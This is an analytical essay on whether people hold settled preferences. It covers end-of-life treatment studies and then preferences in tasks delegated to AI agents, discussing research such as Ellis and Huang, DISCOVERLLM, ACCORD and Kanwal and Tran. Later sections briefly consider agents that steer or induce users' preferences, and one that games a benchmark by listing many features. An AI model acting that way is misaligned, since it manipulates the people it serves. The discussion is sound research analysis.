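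Enke and colleagues note that behaviour in preference tasks often changes dramatically with the stakes. One example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. When the sums are large, people behave more as a theory of rational self-interest predicts. A woman who turns down $1 out of $10 may accept $1,000 out of $10,000. She may dislike unfairness equally in both cases but find $1,000 too much to give up, so her change in behaviour needn't mean she has corrected an error. Her preferences could be settled throughout, but an elicitor who had asked only about the small sum would wrongly predict that she would refuse the $1,000.

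### Decisions about life support

To test whether people already have settled preferences on grave matters, a researcher must ask about the same matter more than once. One such matter is whether to be kept alive by a ventilator, a feeding tube or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Patients who would die without these treatments are often too ill to say whether they want them. In advance care planning, patients discuss and record their wishes beforehand, which helps most if those wishes last.

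Reviews of end-of-life preferences seem to disagree about whether higher stakes settle preferences. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) could calculate a rate of stability for 24 studies. In 17 of them, more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of those, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

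Part of the disagreement comes from the way of counting. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed even once, and some of their studies questioned patients up to seven times. Suppose every patient has a fixed preference for or against a treatment, but gives the wrong answer with probability q each time. The chance that her n answers are not all the same is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ.

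With q = 0.1, 18 percent of patients would appear unstable in a study with two interviews and 52 percent in a study with seven, although nobody had changed her mind in either. Each additional interview here raises the share by about 7 points on average. Murali and colleagues found the same increase per assessment in the 15 better studies, though the uncertainty ranged from 2 to 12 points. Real changes of mind would also accumulate over more interviews, so the match doesn't show that the changes were only noise.

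Reviewers can also read the same result differently. Murali and colleagues contrast studies that found rapid change with one that assessed patients twice over six years and found that fewer than a quarter changed their goals. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* cites what appears to be the same study, by Campos and colleagues, for its "considerable shifts in preferences over time".

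### When most people give the same answer

A high rate of agreement can also arise by chance. Suppose 80 percent of people refuse a treatment in each of two surveys, but each person's second answer is independent of her first. Then 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²) will still give the same answer twice. Of those who refused the first time, 80 percent will refuse again, but only 20 percent of those who accepted will accept again.

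Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. *National end of life treatment preferences are stable over time* reports a similar pattern in a national panel of older Americans. In 2012 and 2018, people said whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment if they were seriously ill, near death, and either in severe pain or severely disabled. According to Physician's Weekly, 76 percent gave the same answer both times about pain, and 86 percent did about disability. Among those who refused at first, 86 percent refused again for pain and 92 percent for disability. Refusal may well be the firmer preference, but refusals would also look more stable if they were simply more common.

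Correcting for chance agreement can change a comparison substantially. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them three times how important various aims were to them. Of these people, 86 percent were consistent about whether being comfortable was important, but only 61 percent were consistent about extending life. However, nearly everyone rated comfort as important, while opinion on extending life was divided. If each person's three answers had been unrelated, about 65 percent would still have been consistent about comfort and about 29 percent about extending life. Both results are well above chance, and much of the difference between them comes from how widely people agreed with each other on each aim.

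### Who changes least

Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were generally more stable among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without serious illness. High stakes may have led these patients to settle their preferences, since treatment decisions are more pressing for someone who may soon need a ventilator. But seriously ill people have usually seen more treatment and talked to more doctors, so they may have firmer views because they know more about treatment.

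In that review, preferences were also more stable among patients who were more educated or had done advance care planning. Planning might help people form lasting preferences, or people who already have them might be more willing to plan. Murali and colleagues report little evidence that planning itself helps. They describe three trials that tested planning between assessments, and none found a significant effect on whether preferences changed. In another study, patients who had planned before it began were more likely to change their minds about where they wanted to die.

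A small study from Granada suggests that people can also learn from someone else's illness. According to *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment (2013)*, 86 percent of 85 older people had the same preferences after 18 months. Their own hospital stays made no difference, but a relative's death did. A person may learn something about treatment from watching someone die on a ward that she couldn't learn from a questionnaire, although grief may also affect what she says afterwards.

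Living wills change less often than people's answers in some of these interviews. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that 700 of 5,646 older Americans, about 12 percent, changed whether their living will asked doctors to limit treatment. But someone could change her mind without amending her living will.

### Frequency against stakes

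Sorting decisions by both stakes and practice makes the two easier to separate. *The consistency of self-reported preferences for everyday living* covers frequent decisions with little at stake. Van Haitsma, Abbott and colleagues asked 37 nursing home residents and 50 students about their everyday preferences twice, about a week apart. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.90, so even on some everyday matters, people's answers barely hold for a week.

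| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | Everyday routines. van Haitsma and colleagues found correlations from 0.11 to 0.90 after about a week. | Trading with one's own money. Slovic reports that reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties. |
| **Rare** | Putting a price on an unpleasant sound. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the starting figure persisted through nine rounds. | Accepting life support. Auriemma and colleagues found more than 70 percent of preferences stable in 17 of 24 studies. Murali and colleagues found at least half of patients changing in 10 of 25. |

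The four cells use different measures, so nobody can subtract one from another to find the effect of stakes. The evidence is weakest for frequent decisions with high stakes, because a loss that feels harsh in a laboratory is small compared with a dealer's losses in a bad month. Smoking might be a better example, since people do it daily and it can kill them, but addiction makes it harder to interpret the very steady answers that Bagaïni and colleagues found.

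### Grave and unfamiliar

Rare, high-stakes decisions meet some of the conditions on Fischhoff's list but not others. A woman deciding whether she would accept a ventilator has a strong motive to think about it and has probably heard other people's views. But she has never been on one, she can't try both options, and the outcome is uncertain. She has to weigh months of life against pain, dependence and the strain on her family, and what she wants as a patient may conflict with what she wants as a mother.

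People don't always think about a choice, even when they have good reason to. Older patients with several chronic illnesses have good reason to consider what care they want at the end of life. Yet in four studies covered by *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, between 12 and 42 percent of patients preferred none of the specific treatments or had not formed a preference, because nobody had explicitly discussed the alternatives with them.

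Those who did answer often did so in an orderly way. In three other studies, fewer patients chose treatment as death or decline became more likely, and more chose it when it could extend their lives for longer. They may have been deriving their answers from basic values by a fairly dependable rule. If so, some of the changes that researchers count as instability are responses to changed circumstances. For example, a patient who accepts a ventilator while she expects to recover, and refuses it when she no longer does, is applying the same values to a worse prognosis.

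If that explained most of the changes, preferences should change when health does, but the evidence for this is mixed. Nine of the studies in Auriemma and colleagues' review looked for such a link and together found no consistent one. Murali and colleagues describe six later studies that did link health to changes, but patients with poorer well-being were more likely to change their preferences in one study and less likely in another. Distress, hopelessness and misunderstanding of their prognosis also contributed to changes in some studies. NEJM Clinician describes a Yale University study of 189 people with advanced illness, who were interviewed at least every four months for up to three years. Nearly half gave inconsistent answers over time about whether they would risk disability to avoid death, and inconsistency was common even among those whose health stayed the same.

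Murali and colleagues found no difference between how often patients changed their broad goals and how often they changed their preferences about particular treatments. This may not count against the view that basic values are settled and only specific answers are constructed, because a goal such as "comfort rather than longer life" is already a trade-off between two values. A patient can care about both throughout her illness and still change her mind about which should come first. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, a Swiss survey, cites a finding that about a third of Dutch adults could not make a clear choice between quality and length of life, though many of them may have been sure that both mattered.

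Most of the Swiss respondents refused life-prolonging treatment but said they would want CPR. These answers may be consistent, even though they look contradictory, because the treatment question described someone in very bad health, while the CPR question didn't specify the person's health or where the emergency would happen. Someone might reasonably want CPR if she collapsed in the street today, but not in the last week of a terminal illness. The researchers would have to ask both questions about the same circumstances to find out whether her preferences conflicted.

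A person can still have a settled preference about something grave that she has never faced, if one value decides it by itself. A woman whose religion forbids blood transfusions can know that she would refuse one without ever having needed one. She has nothing to weigh, so it matters little that she hasn't practiced weighing. In one study that Murali and colleagues describe, patients who wanted to die at home were the least likely to change their minds, and those with no clear preference at first were the most likely.

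These studies may also be weaker evidence about high stakes than their subject suggests. In 19 of the 25 that Murali and colleagues reviewed, researchers collected answers only by questionnaire. The treatments were matters of life and death, but answering a questionnaire usually doesn't commit anyone to anything. A patient who tells her doctor not to restart her heart is making an actual decision, and she may think harder about it than she did for a researcher.

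Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, rather than rely on preferences recorded earlier. Slovic suggests that patients and doctors weigh the reasons on each side and work out a rationale. This may also protect the patient from regret, though he accepts that quite different rationales could be equally legitimate. Writing the reasons down would help when the patient can no longer speak. If her file records only "no ventilator", a doctor can't tell whether she would refuse one for two days after routine surgery. If it also records that she dreads being kept alive with no hope of recovery, the doctor has some reason to think she would accept the two days.

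## Whether people have preferences about novel tasks they give to AI

A doctor's notes on a patient's reasons are useful because someone may later face a choice the patient did not foresee. People who give a task to an AI agent leave it many such choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The cheapest ticket may have an extremely long layover and may be nonrefundable, in which case the agent would have followed her instruction but bought her a journey she didn't want.

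Most people dislike spending a night in an airport and would say so if asked, so this traveller probably had a preference and left it out. But the agent also has to decide things she may never have considered, such as whether nine hours in Singapore are worse than two changes of plane. She mentioned neither in her instruction, so the agent can't tell from it whether she left out a preference or hasn't formed one.

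### Four reasons for a missing instruction

Someone may leave a detail out of an instruction for any of four reasons:

| Her state of mind | Example | What would help the agent |
|---|---|---|
| She has a preference but didn't state it | She would never accept a night in an airport, and thought that was obvious | A direct question |
| She has a preference but can't easily put it into words | She can recognise an exhausting itinerary, but can't give a rule for hours, airports and times of day | Itineraries to accept or reject, or her past bookings |
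| She hasn't formed a preference | She has never weighed nine hours in Singapore against $300 | Information and time to think |
| She is indifferent | She doesn't care which of two similar airports she changes at | Nothing, since either will do |

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in a taxonomy of what users want from AI systems. A detail is "underconstrained" if any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. It is "underexpressed" if she has a specific answer in mind that she hasn't conveyed, and "indeterminate" if she has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others when she saw them. "Underexpressed" covers both preferences people forget to mention and preferences they can't describe. In one example, a parent knows what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but can't state the criteria to a system meant to watch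 for it. Asking the parent for the criteria again won't help much, but showing them a few pictures might.

The taxonomy draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions are partial, meaning that a person can commit to an end without settling every detail of how to reach it. The traveller fully intends to fly to Washington even though she hasn't thought about where to change planes. If she doesn't care where, the agent can choose for her, but if she would care once she saw the options, she still has a decision to make.

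Ram and colleagues applied the taxonomy to systems described in 198 papers on human-computer interaction and found that indeterminate and underconstrained details made up a large part of the cases. This is better evidence about designers than about users, because the researchers coded what each design presupposed, and a system's description can't show what its users had in mind. They also included only open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, in which people often start with loose ideas.

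An agent can't reliably tell why a traveller left something out by asking her one question. If it asks "How long a layover would you accept?", she may remember a limit she already has, find that she can't put her rule into words, or make up a number. The agent could learn more by showing her several itineraries. If she is indifferent between two of them, a small discount on either should lead her to choose it. If she has a preference she can't describe, she should reject the same itineraries whatever other options she sees. If she is still forming a preference, her choice may depend on which itineraries she saw first. But few people would go through several rounds of this to book a single flight.

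### The argument from novelty

The argument that people lack preferences about new tasks has five steps:

1. People settle their preferences on specific questions through familiar, repeated and consequential choices.
2. A novel task that someone delegates raises choices she has not met before.
3. So she has no settled preference on many of those choices.
4. A question can only retrieve a preference that already exists.
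5. So the agent can't find out what it needs to know by asking her.

Premise 1 is too strong, because a lack of practice doesn't show that a person has no preference. Practice often makes answers steadier, but people can have settled preferences about things they have never faced, such as a blood transfusion that their religion forbids.

Premise 2 does not account for how much of a new task may be familiar. Suppose our traveller asks an agent to organise her first move to another city. The agent has to choose a date, compare prices and decide how early the movers may arrive. She has made trade-offs between money and convenience for years, and she knows how she feels about getting up at six. The only unfamiliar decision may be whether to ship her piano, sell it or leave it with her sister.

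Delegation can also make a familiar task unfamiliar. When the traveller books her own flight, she picks from the options on a page. To instruct an agent, she has to describe in advance how to choose from pages neither of them has seen. She has often chosen flights but has never written rules for choosing them. Under Fischhoff's conditions, the unfamiliar form of the question makes her less likely to have an articulated value.

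Even when a choice is new, a basic value may determine the answer. If the piano was her mother's and family matters more to her than anything else involved, she'll refuse to sell it as soon as someone suggests it. She would probably give the same answer however the agent asked. The case is harder when her values conflict, for example because the new flat is small and shipping the piano would use up her savings.

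Some gaps also matter too little to be worth a question. Let p be the chance that the agent, left to itself, picks something she would reject on reflection, and p′ the chance of this if it asks her first. If a bad choice would cost her L, and answering would cost her c in time and attention, the agent should ask only if

(p − p′) × L > c.

For the brand of packing tape, L is so small that the agent should just choose. If she already has a preference and can state it, p′ is close to zero, so asking is worthwhile when the matter is important. If she has no preference about the piano, a quick question may hardly reduce the risk of a choice she regrets, because her quick answer could be as poor a guide as the agent's guess. A high L is then a reason to go beyond asking, by helping her think or storing the piano until she has decided.

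Premise 4 is true, but people usually answer a question whether or not they already had a preference to retrieve. A question can also prompt someone to form a preference, and an agent can use evidence other than her answers, such as her past choices. So step 5 doesn't mean asking is useless.

The argument therefore holds best for choices that are new, put the principal's values in conflict, and matter enough for her to regret a bad result. Most experiments on delegation have not measured how often delegated tasks involve such choices.

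### Showing an agent what you want

Ellis and Huang tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI agent better by describing them or by making choices. They recruited American adults online in early 2026 and analysed data from 267, after excluding six who wrote uninformative instructions and 23 who had pasted text into theirs. Each subject first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. She could still see those choices while she wrote instructions for an agent that would later choose between similar lotteries for her. She then made 13 new choices herself, without knowing that the researchers would use them to test the agents.

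One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the subject's later choices from her earlier ones, and another copy predicted them from her instructions. Any of the agents' decisions or her own later ones could determine her bonus, so she had a reason to write good instructions. The researchers also asked Claude to write instructions for her based on her 13 earlier choices.

| What the AI model knew about the subject | Later choices predicted |
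|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from her earlier choices | 73% |
| Her earlier choices | 74% |

People are similar enough that a model with no information about the subject predicted her choices correctly 65 percent of the time. With her own instructions it was right 71 percent of the time, and with her earlier choices, 74 percent. The difference between 71 and 74 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a choice out of 13. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the less obvious questions.

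The instructions Claude wrote predicted significantly more choices than the subjects' own instructions did, and about as many as the choices themselves did. A text could therefore convey nearly everything useful in the choices, but most people did not write one. Mainly for this reason, Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to difficulty of expression. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects'. Subjects were more likely to write words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude tended to write about expected value.

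The result is hard to explain if subjects had no preferences. If the differences between their choices had been random, a subject's first 13 choices would not have helped predict her next 13. Something carried over, and her instructions conveyed only part of it.

However, Claude could see her choices when it wrote the instructions, so they were a summary of her behaviour. They don't show that she could have given the same description if she had tried harder, since a person can choose by a consistent rule without knowing what it is. The quality of the summary also depended on the model that wrote it. When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions and made the predictions, it was right 71 percent of the time, no better than with people's own instructions. With Claude's instructions, it was right 74 percent of the time.

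Claude mispredicted 26 percent of choices, but subjects could have had no preference on about half the questions. If a subject tosses a coin on a share g of the questions, no model can be right more than 1 − g/2 of the time on average, so an accuracy of 74 percent is possible with g as high as 0.52. Subjects may also have had imprecise preferences, or preferences that Claude failed to infer. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk did about equally well, at 75 percent, which suggests that Claude wasn't missing anything simple. The later lotteries were similar to the earlier ones but not identical, so we don't know how often subjects would have made the same choice if asked the same question twice.

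Ellis and Huang also counted how often each subject's early choices showed patterns like the Allais paradox, on a scale from zero to four. With each additional pattern, the accuracy of predictions fell by 4.1 percentage points when the agent had the subject's instructions, but by only 2.6 when it had her choices. They suggest that subjects who showed more of these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Some of these subjects may also have had less definite preferences, which would help explain why both kinds of prediction got worse.

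Subjects were also poor judges of which method suited them. The agent given their choices did better for 46 percent of them, the agent given their instructions did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the better agent when they had to choose one, which is not significantly more than half. An agent that asks "Have you told me everything I need?" may therefore get a confident but mistaken yes. Ellis and Huang cite Imas and colleagues (2025), who found that people differ substantially in how well they state their preferences to AI agents, and that these differences affected the economic results when the agents acted for them.

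None of this tests the argument from novelty directly, because each subject had already made 13 choices of the kind she was describing when she wrote her instructions. Those choices may have helped her form a preference as well as revealed one. To test the argument, an experimenter could ask half the subjects for instructions before showing them any lotteries. If people only have trouble expressing their preferences, these early instructions should predict later choices nearly as well as instructions written after practice, provided the subjects understand what they are describing.

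### Planning a trip and a move

For *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) observed people working on tasks they might actually delegate. They asked 12 participants, aged 20 to 27, to design one interface for planning a trip and another for relocating to a new city. The participants could use a chatbot, a notepad, a drawing canvas and a tool that turned written descriptions into working mock-ups.

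All 12 participants stated their goals in phases, starting with a basic aim and asking for more after they saw the result. One said, "After I see something, I might have different ideas." Xu and colleagues conclude that intent emerges through interaction instead of being complete at the start.

That participant seems to be describing a preference she had not yet formed. But people might also state their goals in phases for other reasons. Eleven of the 12 participants had a poor idea of what the AI could do, and several doubted that it would understand them. Someone who expects to be misunderstood may sensibly start with a simple request and keep the rest for later. Another participant assumed that a button for adding bookmarks would come with a way to delete them, so she had a preference but thought it too obvious to mention. The participants were also designing software, which most people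 never do, so being vague about a screen's layout doesn't mean they would be vague about more familiar choices, such as where to travel.

Xu and colleagues wanted to build a better tool, and for that purpose it mattered little why participants stated the goals late. A researcher could investigate the reason by asking participants to write down everything they wanted, then showing each a randomly chosen mock-up. If their later requests depended heavily on which mock-up they had seen, they were probably forming new wants. If the requests were much the same in every group, the mock-ups had probably reminded them of wants they already had.

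### Intent that only grows

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, train language models to help users who don't yet know what they want. They do this with simulated users, whose wants they represent as trees that run from the general to the specific. One branch might run from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". Let Iₜ be the set of wants that a user has formed by turn t of the conversation. The model assumes that

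I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T,

so the user can add wants but never drop one. If R(Iₜ) is the set of wants one step further down the branches, her wants after the assistant's next response are

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {wants in R(Iₜ) that the response asks about or satisfies}.

Suppose the user knows only that she wants a poem about an animal. If the assistant writes one about a dog, she realises that she wants the poem to be about a pet. She still can't say that she wants a cat, even if the assistant asks what type of pet she has in mind. Seeing enough near misses can also bring her closer to recognising what she wants. During training, the assistant earns a point for each new want the user forms and loses up to a point for responses that are too long.

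The training usually improved performance. In creative writing, Kim and colleagues raised the discovery score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 45.2, compared with 39.0 for the best version without their training. But in technical writing, their best version of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 49.0, while the untrained model scored 49.1. A rival version of Llama, trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, scored below the untrained model on all three tasks.

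The rival's poor result is partly due to the simulation's rules, which prevent users from answering open questions about wants they haven't formed. A real person who wanted a cat but forgot to mention it would answer an open question immediately.

The simulation also assumes that the wants a user can't yet express are already definite. Kim and colleagues built each tree from a finished work, such as a story, by having a language model list the requirements it met and then make them more general in stages. If the story contained a cat, the simulated user wants a cat, and she can't turn out to be equally happy with a dog. Like Simonson with his pillow, she has complete preferences before the conversation starts, and the simulation only prevents her from expressing them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of preferences and not their construction, so an assistant can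 reveal what a user is already disposed to want but can't direct her towards something else. Training a model on such users therefore doesn't teach it to notice when it is steering someone.

The researchers also tested their training with 75 real people, who each wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three models. The interaction was rated 8 or more out of 10 by 84 percent of those who used the specially trained model, 80 percent of those who used the ordinary model, and 72 percent of those who used the ordinary model with a prompt about helping users discover their intent. If the groups were equal in size, these figures represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the specially trained model received one more high rating than the ordinary model.

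Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal of preference in only four of the 75 conversations. This gives some support to their assumption that wants only accumulate, at least within one session. It doesn't show where the wants came from, because a writer who adopted the assistant's suggestions and kept them would also show no reversals. Some participants felt that the model had anticipated their thoughts, which could mean that it found a want they already had or that they liked what it offered. Ram and colleagues call intents "induced" when people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea, and these participants' remarks would sound the same whether or not this had happened.

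### Preferences triggered by a mention

*ACCORD* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents that shop or book travel for simulated users. Some of the users have what the researchers call triggered preferences, which they form only when the agent mentions something relevant. For example, a runner may not know that some shoes contain carbon-fibre plates, and may decide that she wants them when the agent describes such a pair. The researchers tested five language models on 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five, under the standard prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1:

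| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Held but not mentioned at first | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Held with some flexibility | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy, so the user must accept an alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by something the agent mentions | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to satisfy them. The researchers call triggered preferences the hardest kind for every model on both tasks. That is true of shopping, although those scenarios contained only about 35 triggered preferences in total. In travel, preferences that were impossible to satisfy scored lower than triggered ones in six of the ten combinations of model and prompt. Instructing the models to consider their uncertainty about the user did not consistently help. The newest of these models are from 2025, so current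 ones may do better.

The researchers wrote each triggered preference into the simulated user's instructions before the conversation began, although such a preference is supposed not to exist until the agent mentions the feature. The instructions told the user to reveal it only if the agent brought it up. The same instructions included preferences that the user holds but doesn't mention, with a rule to reveal them when asked. To create triggered preferences for travel, the researchers had a language model invent a feature that the best option had and its three closest competitors lacked.

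The scoring also treats a triggered preference as if the user had held it all along. Suppose the user's instructions contain a triggered preference for a meal, and an agent books a flight without a meal and never mentions meals. The agent loses marks for not satisfying a preference that, by the benchmark's own definition, the user never formed. The penalty could be defended on the grounds that the user would have been happier with the meal and a good travel agent would have mentioned it, which is often true of real travellers. But this defence assumes that the user was already disposed to value the meal. A simulation can stipulate that, while an agent with a real user has to find out.

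An agent could score well on triggered preferences by mentioning as many features as possible. Real shoppers would soon tire of this, and some would buy shoes with carbon plates when they would have been content with ordinary ones. An agent that raises a useful possibility may say the same thing to the customer as one that sells an unnecessary extra.

Agents may well learn useful habits from simulated users like these, such as showing people options instead of asking them for rules. But the simulations don't measure how often people lack preferences about the tasks they delegate, because the researchers decided in advance how often the simulated users would lack them.

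### Whether intentions are easier to ask about than values

Gaps in people's preferences also bear on what AI systems should aim at. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "intent alignment" for the goal of building AI that tries to do what its operator wants. A claim associated with this goal is that an operator's intentions are easier to query than human values. The operator is one person with a task in mind, and she can look at a draft and say what is wrong with it. Human values cover far more, people disagree about them, and few could state them in full.

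Gaps need not undermine this claim. If Bratman is right that intentions are partial, an agent can understand what the traveller intends without a complete list of her preferences. It may know that she wants to be in Washington by Thursday and that she hasn't thought about layovers. An agent trying to do what she wants has to notice this gap and handle it sensibly, for example by asking her or holding a ticket that she can cancel.

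However, adults' basic values seem to change slowly over many years, while their answers to specific questions often depend on how someone asks. The traveller can name a maximum layover in two seconds and may struggle for an hour to explain what matters to her in life, yet her views about what matters may be more settled than her layover limit. Intentions are easier to query than values if "easy to query" means that she can readily give an answer. They may not be, at least for new kinds of task, if it means that the answer describes something she already wanted and will still want next month.

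An agent still needs specific answers. A traveler may be thrifty all her life, but the agent can't tell from that alone whether to send her through Singapore to save $300. It could, however, use her values to check her answers. If she has always put rest before money and now accepts a nine-hour layover to save money, the agent has a reason to ask again before it buys the ticket.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, raise a deeper objection to aligning AI systems with people's existing preferences. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, which are relatively persistent. All the layers can change, and people form them partly through interaction, including the questions others ask them. If a system helps create a preference and then satisfies it, the person's satisfaction doesn't show that the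 system respected her agency. The same is true of intentions, since an agent that asks about a gap and follows the answer has done what its operator wanted but may also have influenced what she wanted.

Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should try to improve people's well-being within certain limits, including a limit on how much they change people's preferences. They measure this influence at time t as

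Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

Here θₜ is the person's state of preference, π is the system's way of acting, π₀ is a baseline, and d measures the distance between the two expected states. The system must keep Δ small at each step and keep its total over time within a limit.

This measure is hard to apply to a gap in someone's preferences. If the baseline is that the traveller books her own flight, the layout of the booking site, rather than the agent, will influence her. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context, but for a new choice, every baseline may involve some outside influence on her preference.

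Averaging can also hide influence. Suppose θ runs from −1 (a firm dislike of long layovers) to +1 (a firm liking for them), and the traveller would stay at 0 without the agent. If the agent talks her into one extreme or the other with equal probability, the expected state is still 0, so Δ is 0, even though she always ends up with a strong preference that the agent gave her. A better limit would compare the full range of possible results, not just their averages.

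A more cautious rule would let the agent act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing under every preference being considered. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a criterion from Carroll and colleagues and object that it would often recommend inaction. If the rule covered every preference the traveller might form, hardly any flight would pass, since she could come to dislike almost anything about a flight.

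Kanwal and Tran also concede that systems with limited and passing influence may need only a simple model of preferences. An agent that books one flight can probably ask the traveler about the layover and follow her answer with little harm, even if the question created her preference. An agent that books all her travel for years has more influence, because it chooses which flights she sees and may turn an offhand answer into a standing rule.

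Ram and colleagues suggest that systems should record which parts of an intent came from the user and which from the system, and how committed the user is to it. Almost none of the systems they reviewed distinguished a tentative wish from a firm commitment. An agent that kept such a record could note that our traveller once accepted a nine-hour layover, at the agent's suggestion, to save $300.
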